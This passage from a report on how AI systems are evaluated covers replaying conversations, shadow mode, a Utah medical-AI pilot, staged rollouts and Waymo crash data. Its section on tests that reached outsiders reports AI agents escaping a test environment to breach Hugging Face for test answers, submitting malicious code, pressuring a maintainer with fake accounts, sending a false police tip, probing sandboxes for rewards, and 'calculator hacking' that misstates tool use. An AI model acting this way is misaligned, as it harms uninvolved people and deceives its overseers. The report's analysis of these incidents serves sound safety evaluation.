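Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed. METR times contractors who are new to the work, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, that could explain most of the twelvefold gap at 50%, but the predictions would still be three to four times too long at 80%.

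The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in success rates. If OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the rough fit would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. If the same is true of office work, an agent with a 16-minute horizon may be only slightly better than one with a 9-minute horizon, and the large ratios exaggerate the difference in ability.

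OpenAI's data also have weaknesses. For its September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Researchers also intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar describes the November figures as work completed without human intervention, which is closer to METR's test.

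Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement since March, Infobae reports. Such changes could also hide improvement. If researchers give a better agent vaguer and harder tasks, its success rate may stay flat. This makes it hard to assess Naam's argument that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

Naam also argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them. METR's update partly supports this, since models did worse on its new tasks that require judgement.

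AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more demanding test. A Princeton-led team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model use to answer them. Those researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' failure to change direction would be hard to detect in a test where a program reports whether each attempt worked.

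### What a laboratory can answer

Laboratory tests can usually show what an agent does in a situation that testers have specified, but not how often that situation arises in deployment or what people will do in response.

| A laboratory can answer | Real use has to answer |
|---|---|
| Can the agent complete this attack with these tools and this budget? | How often do defenders notice and stop it? |
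| How often does it mishandle a request in Chinese? | How many users write in Chinese, and what do they ask for? |
| Does it send a payment twice after a timeout? | How often do payments time out, and does anyone notice the duplicates? |
| Does a safety instruction survive when the scaffold summarises the record? | Which instructions do people rely on after months of use? |
| Do two copies collude in a simulated market? | What happens when agents from many companies trade with each other? |
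| Does a sentence saying "this is a test" change its behaviour? | Does it behave the same way when the consequences are real? |

For some questions in the second column, waiting for evidence from real use isn't acceptable. If an agent might help someone make a biological weapon, the first clear evidence could be an attack. Developers then have to decide from laboratory results and their best estimate of what those results miss.

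## How are systems tested under real conditions, and what does that risk?

Developers can limit the harm from real-world testing by choosing how many people a mistake could affect. The safest method tests the system on past requests, so its mistakes affect nobody. Riskier methods let the system act, first with a person approving each action, then for a growing number of users.

### Replaying past conversations

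*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on old ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply, which the user never sees. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the rate after release. Once the model is public, they run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

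When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right 84% of the time about whether it would become more or less common. On the kinds that OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts also covers, replay was right 92% of the time, while the prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates. Overall, replay did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was hard to improve on because many rates barely changed. Of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay was closer than that assumption on 8.

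The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model, and the real rate would have been more than three times that limit. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without them, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

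Replaying real conversations saves labour because the same conversations can test for many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas OpenAI notes that each new purpose-built evaluation takes time to create. If generating and checking a reply cost 5 cents, 100,000 replies would cost $5,000. If none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 3 in 100,000. Replay also gives the model few signs that it is being tested, since nearly everything it reads is real.

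But each replay ends after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. It also can't cover requests that people will make only after the new model offers new features. And a replay of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

Agents are harder to replay because their next command depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model use the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, and gave it a copy of the code from the time and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Asked to pick the real session from a pair, a judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the imitating model lacked the code and network access. They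 also replayed sessions with the model that had originally produced them, and it misbehaved about as often as it had in the original sessions, which is better evidence that the method works than how real the simulations look.

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time.

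### Running silently beside the current system

Old conversations go out of date, so a developer may instead run the new system alongside the one in use. Both receive the same live requests, but only the current system's answers take effect. Engineers often call this shadow mode. In a car, the new software can calculate how it would steer and brake while a person or the older software drives.

Shadow mode measures how often the new system disagrees with the current one on today's requests, and whether it can keep up with the real workload. The operator has to pay for a second system and for someone to judge the disagreements. Suppose a service renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and the systems disagree on 5% of them. At five minutes each, a clinician would need about 42 hours to review the 500 disagreements. If both systems make the same mistake, nobody will notice unless the operator also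 checks some of the cases where they agree.

A silent system's choices are also never carried out, so testers can't observe their results. If the new software would have braked a second earlier, they can't tell whether the driver behind would have stopped in time. For agents, this problem grows with the length of the task, because once the two systems choose differently, testers no longer know what the new one would have faced next.

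### Doctors approve first and spot-check later

Utah lets companies test medical AI under temporary exemptions from state law. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces with an app and fill in their medical history, and the AI chooses from eight topical medicines. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.

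After the 500th patient, physicians check only a sample. HealthDay reports that they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports a weekly sample.

The rule of three shows how much the first two stages could establish if nobody finds a serious error.

| Patients reviewed | Upper limit on serious errors | Upper limit if physicians miss half of them |
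|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Nolla estimates that 100,000 people in Utah have acne at any given time. If its AI treated them all, an error rate just under 0.6% would mean almost 600 serious errors.

These limits also assume that the cases are independent. Suppose 2% of patients have another skin condition that the AI can mistake for acne. The first 500 patients would include about ten such patients, and ten correct decisions would show only that the AI gets fewer than about 26% of these cases wrong.

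Physicians may not catch every error either, especially if they judge from the same photographs as the AI. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah. The state reports that in early results, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the disagreements generally carried mild risks. These results are encouraging, but when clinicians disagree among themselves, one reviewer's opinion can't settle whether the AI was wrong.

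Evidence accumulates slowly once sampling begins. Lowering the limit from 0.6% to 0.1% would take another 2,500 reviews without a serious error. If physicians review one prescription in ten, the AI will write 25,000 in the meantime, and nobody will check 22,500 of them.

Companies have a strong financial reason to relax the checks. If a reviewer's time costs $150 an hour, a three-minute review costs $7.50, which is more than the roughly $5 a month that Nolla charges for its app. Reviewing only one prescription in ten would cut the average cost to 75 cents per prescription.

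The pilot's narrow scope keeps the likely harm small. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes severe acne, oral medicines and pregnant patients, and that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Because of the pilot's restrictions, a good result would provide little evidence about an AI that prescribed pills.

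Critics have objected mainly to the later stages. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that pilots of this kind make human review episodic instead of continuous. The state defended the first stage well, but it didn't address what happens when physicians see only a sample of renewals.

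### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged rollout, a developer exposes more people to a system as the evidence improves. Waymo begins driving in a new city with a specialist in the car. It then removes the specialist and carries only employees, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston it served more than 100,000 invited riders between February and August 2026 before opening to everyone.

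Releasing a new version to a small share of users first gives the developer time to notice a problem before it reaches everyone. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million sessions a day, and a new version fails badly once in 100,000 sessions. If the developer takes a week to notice, a full release will produce about 700 failures, while a release to 1% of users will produce about 7. Starting small delays the full release and requires staff to watch the results.

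The first users may also differ from later ones. People who join a waiting list for a driverless taxi probably know more about how it works than tourists who hail one at the airport. Some harms, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, develop too slowly to appear during a short stage.

### What Waymo's miles can settle

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

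| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The comparison depends partly on how many human drivers' crashes go unreported. Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers because US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The result for serious injuries doesn't need the adjustment, and it is too large to be chance even though Waymo's count is only 3.

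An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Excluding duplicate reports and minor scrapes, it found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

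Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would narrowly fail their test for being no worse than human drivers. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, it would take more than 40 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles they calculated were needed for a precise estimate.

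Some types of crash are also too rare to judge. Waymo had 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The human figures exclude freeways, so they can't show how safe Waymo is there. Because the record combines many versions of the software, a fault in the newest version could be hard to see among the miles driven by older ones.

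### Incident reports without a denominator

Other driverless-car companies must report their crashes to the US government but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This can show, for example, that a smaller share of driverless crashes happen at junctions, but not whether a company's cars crash more often than human drivers do.

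Incident counts can be misleading if they aren't adjusted for use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported incidents with autonomous vehicles rose slightly over time, while incidents per mile fell. Neither trend was statistically clear, but a growing fleet can have more crashes even as each car becomes safer.

Chatbot developers know how many conversations take place but not which ones went wrong. OpenAI has models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, then look for anything ChatGPT did to cause it. This can uncover problems nobody thought to test for, but it will probably miss wrong answers that pleased the user.

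### When tests reached outsiders

At least four organisations disclosed in 2026 that their tests had reached the systems of people uninvolved in the testing. In the most serious case, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test answers.

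According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached accounts on other services and OpenAI's own internal systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already gone to the police, and five days passed between its public disclosure and OpenAI's.

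OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the damage, tightened its controls and delayed the release of Astra. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI could have acted sooner, as a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

AISI reported that, also in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cyber test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, and it responded with the pause and tighter controls described earlier.

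In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case, Fortune reported, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, whose site marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Meta also said during the summer that its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests, according to Axios.

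### Isolation or realism

Cutting off the internet protects outsiders but makes a test less like real use. An offline agent can't read current web pages, deal with a service that changes its rules or get an answer from a stranger. A model may also infer from missing or broken connections that it is being tested.

Poor isolation can even encourage the behaviour that testers fear. Axios reports that during one of OpenAI's training runs, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their permitted tools were missing or didn't work. Some completed their tasks this way and received a reward for it. Developers therefore need isolated environments in which the permitted tools work, and building these costs more than disconnecting a system from the network. OpenAI said that its stricter controls also slowed its research.

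Isolating the test environment doesn't remove the risk either. The risk remained in OpenAI's test even though the environment had no direct internet access. Testers still have to watch the runs and be ready to stop them.

Repeating a test on live systems makes the result more precise but puts more people at risk. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming an outsider, a test with 2,400 runs has a 91% chance of harming someone. Testers can reduce this risk with copies of websites, accounts created for the test, and read-only connections, which would prevent an agent from sending a false tip through a police website, for example. They can also pay organisations to serve as targets, a role companies already accept when they hire people to test their security. None of these methods fully reproduces the open internet.

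OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that the cyber abilities its models had shown in tests carry over to real systems. An isolated test couldn't have provided this evidence, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

### Testing early or learning from use

Testing just before public release would not have prevented the breach, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To prevent such incidents, developers have to test models before their own staff use them and before running dangerous evaluations on them. Testing during training could also reveal that a model is being rewarded for the wrong behaviour while changing the training is still cheap. But the model keeps changing during training, so developers have to repeat the tests.

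Some faults are so common that testers can find them before trying a system in public. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a closed track. The system demonstrated only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

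The argument for learning from use is strongest when the current situation is dangerous. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones. Nolla makes a similar case for its AI, saying that patients in Utah wait an average of 61 days for a dermatologist and that 11 counties have none.

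RAND's result depends on the cars already being safer than human drivers, which a developer has to establish before it removes the driver. The argument also applies only when delay harms the public. Delaying safer cars means more road deaths, but nobody outside OpenAI would have been worse off if it had postponed its hacking test by a month.

### Who agreed to the risk

Waymo's passengers choose to get in, but pedestrians have no say in whether driverless cars use their streets. Pedestrians appear to have benefited so far, with 7 injury crashes compared with an expected 93. That is a good reason to let the cars continue, but nobody had this evidence when the cars first drove among pedestrians.

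Nolla's patients sign up for the service, so they can at least learn about its risks. It is less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, said of the Doctronic pilot in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company is liable for mistakes as a doctor would be. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which could help an injured patient get compensation.

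Replay uses conversations only from ChatGPT users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removes identifying details first. Replay exposes these users to little risk, but leaving a setting switched on is a weaker form of consent than joining a clinical trial.

Hugging Face and its users did not consent to the test, and the company had to investigate an attack without knowing that it came from one. A tester who can't ask outsiders in advance can still tell them quickly what happened and pay for the damage. Other developers need the details too. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner of Georgetown University called on OpenAI in July to share far more of them so that others could learn from the breach. OpenAI's technical report in August revealed the missed warnings.
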